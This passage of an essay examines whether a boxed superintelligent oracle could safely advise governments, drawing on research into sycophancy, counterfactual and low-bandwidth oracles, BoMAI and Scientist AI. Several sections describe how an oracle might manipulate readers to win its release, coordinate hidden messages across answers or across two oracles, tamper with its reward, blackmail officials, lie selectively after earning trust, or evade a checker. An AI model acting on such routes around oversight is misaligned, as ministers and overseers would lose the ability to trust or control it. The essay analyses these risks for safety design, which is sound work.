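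On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because someone who understands software well can work out much of how to break it. A harsher filter might have removed more, but it would probably have made the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming.

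The political adviser's training data would be harder to filter. Moonshot could name a skill that most of its customers didn't need. A government that removed everything about how people respond to promises, threats and flattery would have to remove most history, journalism and parliamentary debate, and the adviser could then hardly forecast a vote. The operators would also restore some of this information whenever they showed the machine an opinion poll.

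A more modest filter might help. Operators could show the oracle only national statistics and withhold personal files. An oracle that forecasts tax receipts needs to know how millions of households spend money, but not the finance minister's biography. This filter would make it harder for the oracle to target one minister, but it would also rule out questions about coalitions and cabinet votes.

### Four tests for a question

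Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested judging the safety of a question by its answer. An answer is safer if people can check it, reverse its effects, understand it, and use it without much disruption. They also separated predictions, which ask what will happen, from problems, which ask for a way of doing something. Applied to four questions, their tests give roughly these results:

| Question | Type | Can people check the answer? | Can they reverse its effects? | Can they understand it? | How much disruption? |
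|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove this theorem | Problem | Yes, often by computer | Usually, by withdrawing the proof | The theorem, yes; the proof, perhaps not | Usually little |
| Design a better bulldozer | Problem | Mostly, by building and testing one | Mostly, by recalling it | Mostly | Little |
| What would a 1% income-tax rise do? | Prediction | Partly, and only if the rise happens | Partly, by repealing it | The tax, yes; its side effects, less so | Moderate |
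| Redesign the economy | Problem | No, except by trying it | Hardly | No | Enormous |

Asking an oracle for a physical machine, such as a bulldozer, can be safer than asking it for a page of advice. Engineers can test a prototype in a quarry for a year before anyone buys the machine. A hidden flaw might still appear later, but it would affect some bulldozers rather than a whole country.

The income-tax forecast is harder to check than it looks. Officials can compare forecast and actual receipts within about a year, but they can't easily separate the tax rise's other effects from everything else that happens. Suppose the oracle forecasts that the rise will reduce employment by 0.2 percent, and that employment normally moves by about 1 percent a year for unrelated reasons. One year's figures can't show whether the forecast was right. The government would need about a hundred similar tax rises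 to clearly distinguish an average effect of that size from the unrelated changes.

A redesign of the economy fails all four tests. Parliament can repeal a tax with one law, but it can't easily reopen closed factories, buy back what it sold or restore the savings that people spent because they expected a different pension. Ministers would also understand the reasons for only a few of the plan's thousands of choices.

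Asking an oracle for predictions looks safer than asking it to solve problems, because people still choose what to do. A cabinet can turn a problem into several predictions by drafting its own reforms and asking what each would do. This excludes plans that no official understands, but also good ideas that no official would have had. But an oracle whose predictions are scored by a poor rule can steer a government towards a policy that is sure to fail. When people can fully check the solution to a problem, the machine's reasons for offering it matter much less.

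### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best example of a subject where people can check a machine they don't trust. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems". Many of these proofs come with code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). The code spells out each step of the proof, and Lean rejects it if a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

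In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 45 percent came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean allows the numbers to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

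A mathematician has to read two lines for the false version of Fermat's theorem, but about 5,600 lines of definitions for the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, a large family of algebraic objects. Mathematicians who read those definitions still know what they are looking for, because they already agree on what the theorem means.

Ministers don't agree on what makes a tax reform fair. Even the factual question of whether the reform will raise employment depends on how millions of people behave, which can't be derived from axioms.

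### What a policy does and whether it is best

The question "What will this policy do?" may have a correct answer, even if nobody can check it for years. The answer to "Which policy is best?" also depends on whose interests count and how much. Suppose an oracle perfectly forecasts how three pension reforms would change yearly income, in euros per person, for three groups of equal size. The figures for today's children refer to their income as adults.

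| Reform | Pensioners | Workers | Today's children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +300 | +100 | −200 | +200 |
| B | +50 | +50 | +50 | +150 |
| C | −100 | −100 | +600 | +400 |

A government should choose C if it wants the largest total gain, B if it wants no group to lose, and A if it counts only people who are old enough to vote or counts the children's later income at half its value. The ministers could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the reform, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

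Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers too, in which case a superintelligence might know them better than any cabinet. Even then, ministers couldn't tell a correct moral answer from one that served the machine's own goals. They can eventually check a revenue forecast against tax receipts, but they have no statistic for checking whether children deserve more weight than pensioners.

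Values can also enter a question that looks factual. For example, whether a reform would "succeed" depends on what counts as success. If the official who asks the question doesn't define success, the oracle will have to, and its answer will contain a value judgement that nobody asked for and ministers may not notice.

### How approval can reward flattery

When nobody can check an answer, builders may instead ask people whether they like it. Many companies train language models partly in this way. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a numerical reward, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers with high rewards. If people like being agreed with, the model learns to agree with them, a form of flattery that researchers call sycophancy.

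*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a small bias can grow. In its idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a minister wrongly believes that a tax cut will pay for itself. Before this training, the model agrees with the minister 30 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the mistake. Raters comparing the two answers prefer the agreeable one 60 percent of the time. In the standard reward model, this gives agreement an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. This can turn the raters' mild preference into a strong habit in the model, which now agrees 39 percent of the time if β is 1, 59 percent if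 β is 3, and 76 percent if β is 5.

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what the reader hoped for. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward based on a checker favours wrong answers, the checker is badly specified. The builders of a political adviser could base the reward for some forecasts on real outcomes, but they would have to base the reward for recommendations almost entirely on approval.

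The evidence that human approval causes most of today's flattery is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, with gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap depended heavily on who was judging. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to a public voting site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values in five countries, the gap was −2.3 points.

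*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models for flattery after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example conversations, they already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. So a government that chose its raters carefully might still get a model that flatters, because the model could have learned to flatter from the example conversations.

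Information about the reader makes flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The adviser's record of each minister would be much more detailed than those profiles.

Models can also flatter both sides of a dispute. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a study in which 11 models affirmed users far more than people did and often endorsed incompatible moral claims. Yang and colleagues describe one of its tests, in which the researchers retold a personal conflict from the other party's point of view and counted a model as sycophantic if it absolved both parties. An adviser that behaved like this could support both the finance minister and the health minister when each consulted it about the same budget dispute.

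### Political slant

Flattery also makes it hard to tell which way a model leans. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put questions from American political surveys to six models from five developers. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions that most divided the parties. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

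The models may have read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but they think the models were also guessing what the asker wanted to hear. When the asker stated no identity, the models guessed 75 percent of the time that the asker wanted the answer Democrats favour. When the models were asked to describe this person, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple choice. Removing ministers' names from the input screen might achieve little, because the wording of a question can reveal a lot about who wrote it.

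In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. When the user also stated an opinion, the share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18 to 38 percent, and the share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 to 28 percent.

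A label for the user's political group also shifted the models' positions, but the answers looked more balanced, with rates of 30 and 20 percent. One model, Kimi K2.5, moved strongly to the right when a user from a conservative group expressed a left-wing opinion, so it followed the label rather than what the person said. The experiment may overstate the problem, because the prompt told the models to write for a user with this background, which encourages some tailoring.

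Slant also varies by developer and language. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) summarises earlier audits in which xAI's Grok leaned more conservative than other models, Google's Gemini was closer to the centre, and a DeepSeek model subtly favoured authoritarianism and a Chinese perspective. NIST reports that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

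Developers may be able to adjust a model's political slant directly. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a pattern of activity inside a model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing this pattern as the model wrote shifted its output. A government could use such a method to make its adviser less partisan, but it would first have to decide which setting was neutral.

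These models are far weaker than a superintelligence, which might behave quite differently. But greater ability alone may not remove flattery. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models flattered more, and a system that understood its readers better would also be better at working out what they wanted to hear.

### Asking for consequences

A defender of the proposal can accept most of this and ask the oracle only for forecasts. Ministers can ask what each of the three pension reforms would do to pensioners, workers and children, and then argue about the choice themselves. The forecasts would be useful even to ministers who want opposite things.

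The oracle could even help with the ranking if somebody else supplied the values. Which reform gives the largest total gain and which leaves no group worse off are both factual questions. Each party could submit its own weights and receive its own ranking. Parliament could then see more clearly which disagreements were about facts and which were about values.

Operators could also test for flattery. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the identity of the person asking. The operators could ask for the same revenue forecast once as a supporter of the tax and once as an opponent, resetting the machine in between. If the forecasts differed, at least one would be wrong. Matching forecasts would be weaker evidence, because both could be wrong in the same way, and a superintelligence might recognise the test.

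A list of consequences can still mislead by omission, though the opposition, trade unions and the statistics office could catch some gaps by adding their own questions. Human advisers also leave things out, and they flatter ministers, so the oracle might still be an improvement. But ministers know more about their human advisers' interests and can usually find another expert of similar ability to check the work.

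The safest political questions for an oracle are therefore about the near-term, measurable effects of reforms that people have drafted themselves. A statistics office could check many of the answers within a year or two. Allowing only these questions is much stricter than allowing "only politics and society". It rules out redesigning the economy and most other questions for which a government would want a superintelligence rather than a good team of economists.

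## Oracle designs meant to remove the motive to manipulate

If an oracle's reward depends on what readers do with its answers, it has an incentive to steer them, even when the question is about next year's tax receipts. Several researchers have therefore tried to change the reward. If the oracle gained nothing by influencing a minister, its skill at persuasion would matter much less.

These designs lose part of the original proposal's appeal, which was that a sealed room restrains a machine whatever its goals. A carefully chosen reward restrains only a machine that actually pursues that reward, so each design depends on whether current training methods could produce such a machine.

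### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their main design the counterfactual oracle. Suppose a government asks it what the unemployment rate will be in two years. The oracle gives a number, and the operators immediately switch the oracle off. A random draw decides whether anybody will see the number. In, say, 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators then read the answer. In the remaining cases, called erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits two years for the official statistic, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

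The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the unemployment rate, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E equals 1 if there is an erasure (E) and 0 otherwise. Take minus the squared error as the scoring rule, so that higher scores are better, and let p be the chance of an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is then

p × E[−(F − o)² | E] = −p × [(o − m)² + v],

where m is the expected unemployment rate given that nobody reads the answer, and v is the variance of the rate in those cases. The draw fixes p, and an answer that nobody reads can't change m or v. The oracle controls only (o − m)², which is zero when o = m. Its best answer is therefore the unemployment rate it would expect if the answer stayed secret.

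As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it. An ordinary oracle that gained from escaping would give that answer. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by giving it, because its reward is already zero by the time anybody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the reward. The argument fails if the oracle can influence the draw, can tamper with the scoring system, or has any goal besides the reward.

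### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company number i makes a profit of 26 − i if nobody reads the forecast. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 0.7 × (26 − i) plus 0.6 times the forecast. Company 20, for example, makes 6 if nobody reads the forecast, but 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6.

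The network learned only from the unread rounds. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones. By the formula, when people have read a company's forecast, the company makes 30 percent more than a perfectly trained network predicts. If its builders instead kept refitting an oracle to the results of its public forecasts, it would settle on 10.5 for company 20, and that forecast would come true.

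The experiment shows that this kind of training teaches a network to give the answer that would be correct if nobody read it. It provides little evidence about safety, because a network that can only output a profit figure cannot use arguments to persuade anyone.

### A baseline without a ranking

For unemployment, the counterfactual oracle gives a baseline forecast of what would happen if the government carried on without seeing it. This is useful as a warning. If the oracle forecasts 9 percent and ministers respond with a jobs programme that keeps the rate at 7, the warning has worked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions on future risks, where users want to use the predictions to stop the predicted events from happening.

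Ministers can't tell from the baseline which programme to choose. Suppose that, without the forecast, they would introduce a wage subsidy with probability 0.7 and cut payroll taxes with probability 0.3. Two very different economies could then have the same baseline.

| | Unemployment after the subsidy | Unemployment after the tax cut | Oracle's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy works better | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.9% |
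| Tax cut works better | 7.2% | 6.2% | 6.9% |

Ministers who read "6.9 percent" can't tell which economy they are in. They could ask for a separate forecast for each policy, but the system can score a forecast only if somebody carries out that policy. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test it whenever an erasure happens.

A government could choose policies by lottery, as with the two pension reforms, but only after an erasure. The scoring system would then score the forecast for the policy the lottery picked. With fifty decisions a year and a one percent chance of erasure for each, ministers would have to let the lottery choose a policy about once every two years. They would still have to keep any disastrous option out of the lottery.

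If the oracle's answer is erased, the ministry must not put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle might foresee this, and its forecast would describe a world in which ministers had read the second oracle's answer.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world" once people have read it. Heitzig proposes an oracle that would take its readers' reactions into account but could not choose between self-fulfilling answers. It would instead report a range, worked out by a fixed rule.

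For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach. In the earlier election example, that is from 48 percent down to about 46.7. In the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all come true. If the chance of a run without any forecast were 12 percent, the oracle would report 10 to 12 percent and leave out the 90. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but its range would be 10 to 90 percent, which is too wide to be much help to a finance minister.

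Training an oracle to report such ranges directly would be hard, because proper scoring rules work poorly for sets of numbers. Builders would instead have to use an oracle they already trusted to forecast people's reactions, and compute the ranges from its forecasts.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people have written in advance. They make sure that nothing on the list could lead to the oracle's release. One of the paper's examples limits the oracle to five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers. Pension officials might draft 32 complete reforms, number them, and let the machine display one number.

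The protection depends on which options are on the list. A misaligned oracle could pick whichever reform suited it best, so a cautious government would leave out any it found unacceptable. With only tolerable reforms left, the oracle could contribute at most the difference in value between a tolerable reform and the best one on the list. In a pension system, that difference could still be worth a lot of money.

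Because people read the answers, the problems with self-affecting forecasts return. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Many warnings fail this test. Suppose the government asks which of 32 towns will have the worst floods next winter and rewards the oracle for naming the right one. If the oracle names a town that new barriers could save, ministers will build them and the oracle will be wrong, so it is more likely to be rewarded if it names a town that nobody can protect.

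When an oracle chooses among research projects, the ones it rejects would normally go untested. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. A government could compare two job-training schemes in this way. Officials may judge the results by any standard, but a subjective one rewards the oracle for choosing schemes that please them.

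The oracle must also be designed to maximize only the reward for its current answer. An oracle that cared about its total reward over ten years might pick a worse pension reform now because that reform would make later questions easier. It could also spread a message over several answers. If each answer is one of 32 options, officials can check the options one by one, but four answers in a row allow about a million sequences.

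Using two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. The government asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If officials can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the arrangement is safe. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles gain by supplying matching halves of a message that gets them released. They may be able to do this without communicating, by each working out what the other will do.

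Two harmless halves can also combine into a bad policy. One list might include closing the old tax offices in January, and another opening a new online system in July. Each is sensible when paired with the right half, but together they leave the country unable to collect taxes for six months. One official spending an hour on each pair would need about half a year to check them all.

### Training an oracle to care about one answer

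Both designs require a machine that pursues only the reward for its current answer. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that the counterfactual oracle is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a program compares a model's prediction with the correct answer and adjusts the model. Builders have to keep the model's output from influencing the correct answer, and decide at random after each prediction whether to use it for training. The model can't tell in advance which predictions will be used for training, so if it behaves well on those, it should behave well on the rest.

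Engineers could set up this procedure today, but they would find it harder to know what the trained model was trying to do. One model might try to make its prediction accurate, while another might try to make the scoring computer record a low error. The two would behave identically until they had a chance to tamper with the computer, so training based only on behaviour can't distinguish between them. Nobody has a general solution to inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the intended goal.

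Commenters on that post also worry that a model might come to care about future rounds. Most common training methods discourage this by rewarding performance within a single round. But one commenter imagines a method that scrambles a model whenever it fails and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After many rounds, the surviving models will tend to be those whose behaviour makes their own future success more likely. A ministry might unknowingly create the same selection pressure by replacing its oracle after every embarrassing forecast and keeping the ones that did well.

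Training data would also be scarce. If the oracle answered fifty questions a year and each answer had a one percent chance of being erased and scored, collecting 500 scored answers would take a thousand years. Builders could instead train it on past events, whose outcomes it can't affect. There are plenty of those, but none come from a country that already consulted such a machine.

### Resets and second opinions

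In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed a simpler precaution, which is to reset the oracle after every answer. But the restored copy has the same goals as before, so it can resume any plan it can work out again.

Another design is to put the same question to several oracles and compare their answers. If three oracles with unrelated flaws each had a one in ten chance of recommending a particular bad reform, all three would recommend it one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same model would all recommend it one time in ten. Models from different companies, trained on much the same text, would fall in between. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would reassure ministers only if they knew how independent the oracles were.

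### An agent with no future outside the room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let the machine pursue reward but try to make power over the outside world useless for getting it. Their design is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is "myopic" because it plans only to the end of the current session.

A session in a finance ministry might go like this.

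1. An official enters a sealed room with the computer, bringing the papers on a pension reform. The door locks.
2. The machine displays text on a screen. The official types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
3. When the official presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. Any remaining rewards are zero.
4. The official takes the plan to the cabinet. Nothing that happens there can change the rewards from that session.

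The machine chooses its words only to increase its reward for the current session. Taking over the treasury would not increase that reward, because the session would end before anyone outside could act. This design is stricter than the camera-and-screen proposal, in which the operators sit outside the room and can act on an answer while the machine is still running.

Cohen and colleagues identify a gap in this reasoning. The machine has to learn how the world works, and it might learn the wrong explanation of its reward. The reward could be the number the official types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and both explanations fit the evidence equally well until somebody changes the stored number. A machine that acted on the second explanation might try to trick the official into starting something outside that later altered the stored number.

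To prevent this, the design favours explanations of the world that need little memory during a session. It multiplies an explanation's initial probability by a number β, less than 1, for each unit of memory the explanation requires. If β is one half, an explanation needing ten extra units starts out 1,024 times less likely. Tracking events outside the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so a severe enough penalty should make the machine drop explanations in which outside events affect its reward.

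The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous explanation needs more memory than the true one. As indirect support, Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the task's environment. Under this assumption, they prove that as the penalty grows more severe, the probability that the machine eventually becomes and stays unambitious approaches one. The theorem doesn't establish how long that takes. They argue informally that the machine would learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

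Even an unambitious machine could give a government terrible advice. Its reward depends on convincing the official in the room, so correctness matters only as far as the official can recognise it. A pension plan that impressed the official that day but failed twenty years later would earn the full reward. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can discover the fault, learn from it, and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. That is a reasonable way to improve a design that people can test quickly, but a generation may retire before anybody discovers the fault in a pension plan.

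They take blackmail more seriously, since the machine might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the official gave it a high reward. They argue that the official can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That may be difficult if the government has an urgent deadline, such as passing a budget.

Developers already train models with rewards that end after each task, so they could imitate the sealed session, but they couldn't reproduce the proof. Cohen and colleagues describe their algorithm as "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It also applies its memory penalty to an explicit list of explanations, which an ordinary neural network doesn't contain.

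### Scientist AI

The designs so far assume a machine that seeks reward, and they try to ensure that manipulation doesn't increase that reward. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed instead to train a machine that has no goals of its own. Their design, Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements are to be true and keeps no memory between questions. One component generates theories that could explain the data, and another weighs those theories to calculate a probability.

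Today's language models learn largely by predicting what people write, so they may also learn to imitate people's motives. Scientist AI's data would separate the fact that somebody made a claim from the truth of the claim. "The finance minister said that the tax cut would pay for itself" goes into the data as an observed event. Whether the tax cut will pay for itself is a hidden fact that the system must estimate, together with other possible reasons for the remark, such as an approaching election. If this works, a minister could ask whether a political claim is true and get an answer that doesn't imitate a politician's motives.

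*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would record a moral claim such as "torture is wrong" only as something a person said, and offers no guarantee that the system would find the moral truth. A government could use it to learn how many voters would call a pension reform fair, but would have to decide for itself whether the reform was fair.

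The 2025 proposal dealt with self-affecting forecasts partly by asking counterfactual questions, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. In the 2026 design, the predictor can also estimate what would happen if people read a particular answer. If each of several answers would come true once people read it, as with forecasts about a bank run, separate computer code chooses between them using rules that people have written and can inspect. A government could require the code to choose the forecast of no bank run. That choice would still be political, but parliament could see the rule behind it. The code can also withhold an answer if the predictor gives it too high a probability of causing a specified harm.

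The predictor could also compare policies, which the basic counterfactual oracle can't do. Ministers could ask how likely unemployment is to fall below 6 percent under the wage subsidy, and then under the tax cut. Nobody could check the forecast for the policy they rejected, so they would be relying on training to make the predictor honest in such cases.

### The 2026 safety proof

Bengio and colleagues offer a proof about training the predictor. They require developers to use a fixed set of data and never to reward the predictor, or select between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers. A version that made an election forecast would therefore gain nothing if the forecast changed the result. Developers may add the result to a later version's training data, but only as one more fact to explain.

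The proof groups possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal answers. It shows that

chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

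Those numbers are illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training gives no direct reward for causing harm. How reassuring the inequality is depends on the strength of these two arguments. The second would be weaker if a goal happened to go along with accurate prediction.

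They also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. A hidden goal could then steer its answers on safety while its explanations looked coherent. They expect such a goal to either show up in the explanations or require a rare pattern of errors, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

For a government, the most important limit of the proof is that it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse by people. Some political disasters need only one ordinary mistake, such as a moderately wrong forecast about a fragile bank.

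### Critics and the state of the work

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI could give dangerous answers even if it remained passive. If asked how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an autonomous AI to do the research. A government that asked how to end tax evasion could get a similar answer. Bengio and colleagues propose a separate check to estimate the harm an answer could cause before it is released, which helps if the check detects the danger.

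The same critic doubts that a system can learn cause and effect without acting. Data might show that countries with wage subsidies have high unemployment. This could be because the subsidies fail or because governments introduce them in bad times, and more data of the same kind won't show which. One reply is that the system can use reasonable assumptions, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes, and can also learn from experiments people have already run.

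Current methods can't yet produce the full design. The 2026 paper sets out what converting ordinary text into separate claims and facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that developers could keep much of their current data and technique. Training a system as large as the leading models would still cost billions of dollars. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build the design, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Critics quoted in Wiblin's introduction to the interview fear that the design will arrive too late to matter.

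Bengio also told Wiblin that the next step is to build an agent from the predictor by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal while satisfying a safety goal. A cabinet could do much the same without new software by asking the predictor about every option and always adopting the one with the best chance of success. The predictor and the cabinet together would then behave like an agent, with the cabinet supplying the goal.

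The 2025 proposal includes a simpler version that could be ready much sooner. It would adapt an existing language model to list ways a proposed action could go wrong and estimate the risk. A government could use such a model to check its adviser's recommendations, and even the critic of the full design would like to see one built. But the checker would start from a model trained to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid. It would also need to be about as capable as the adviser, or the adviser might find a way to evade it.

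## Whether people still decide when a better-informed machine advises

Suppose one of these designs works, and the oracle honestly tells the cabinet what it believes. Under the third premise, ministers can still ignore its advice. Defenders of the proposal conclude from this that a decision remains human as long as a human has to approve it. An honest oracle is a good test of that idea because the ministers who follow it are not being deceived.

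### When the minister disagrees

A minister faces a long series of yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether a tax rise would bring in at least a billion euros. The oracle answers 95 percent of them correctly and the minister 60 percent. Their errors are independent, so the oracle is no more likely to be wrong when the minister is. Out of 100 questions, the results would be:

| | Minister right | Minister wrong |
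|---|---|---|
| Oracle right | 57 | 38 |
| Oracle wrong | 3 | 2 |

The minister and the oracle disagree on 41 questions, and the oracle is right on 38 of them, or about 93 percent. A conscientious minister who wants correct answers should therefore defer to the oracle every time they disagree, despite still having a veto.

If the minister defers to the oracle in a share *d* of their disagreements, the chance of a correct decision is 0.60 + 0.35*d*. A minister who never defers is right 60 percent of the time, the same as without the oracle. Deferring in half of the disagreements raises this to 77.5 percent, and always deferring raises it to 95 percent. The oracle improves decisions only when the minister defers to it, so a government can't get its full benefit if ministers still decide for themselves.

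This result hardly depends on the errors being independent. At best, the minister is right on all five questions that the oracle gets wrong. They then disagree 45 times, and the oracle is still right in 40 of those cases, or 89 percent.

A whole cabinet could do better. If 21 ministers were each right 60 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 83 percent of the time. But when the majority disagreed with the oracle, the oracle would still be right about 80 percent of the time. Only a lopsided vote could outweigh it. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the odds that the oracle is right are 19 to 1, and each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. A vote of 14 to 7 gives odds of about 17 to 1, slightly less than the oracle's, while 15 to 6 gives about 38 to 1.

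That calculation holds only if ministers vote before they see the oracle's answer or persuade each other. A cabinet that wanted to keep its veto meaningful could hold a secret ballot before reading the answer. Even then, ministers who had all read the same briefing would tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes would carry less weight than calculated.

Ministers also know some things unusually well. Suppose a finance minister is 97 percent reliable about what her own party will accept. When she and the oracle disagree about that, she is right 63 percent of the time and should overrule it. But if she decides fifty questions a year and one in twenty is of this kind, she and the oracle will disagree on such a question only about once in five years.

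A veto also makes sense when one mistake would be much worse than the other. If the oracle predicts that a military strike will succeed and the minister disagrees, the oracle has a 7 percent chance of being wrong. The minister should refuse if a failed strike would do more than about 13 times as much harm as a successful one would do good.

Career worries could make ministers defer to the oracle even in these cases. Over a four-year term with fifty questions a year, a minister could expect to disagree with the oracle 82 times, and one who always overruled it would be wrong in 76 of those cases. The opposition could list these errors in parliament, whereas a minister who made a mistake by following the oracle could say that anybody would have done the same.

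The discussion so far has assumed that the oracle is honest, but a good record can't show this. An honest oracle that is right 95 percent of the time makes about ten mistakes in 200 answers. A dishonest one could have the same record but choose which ten questions to get wrong. It could also answer honestly for years and lie only about the decision it cared about. If ministers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that their oracle is waiting to lie in this way, 200 good answers should leave that estimate at 10 percent, because an honest oracle of equal ability would have given the same answers. The record is evidence of the oracle's ability, but ministers could easily mistake it for evidence of good intentions.

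### How officials treat machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Dutch experiments published in 2023 found little sign of it. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. The result was the same among 1,345 civil servants.

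Another of these experiments varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more careful. Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when they wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, so officials outside the laboratory had evidently trusted a machine too much.

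*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The researchers conclude that officers can use their discretion to correct a faulty system, but that a fair system may do little to counter officers' biases.

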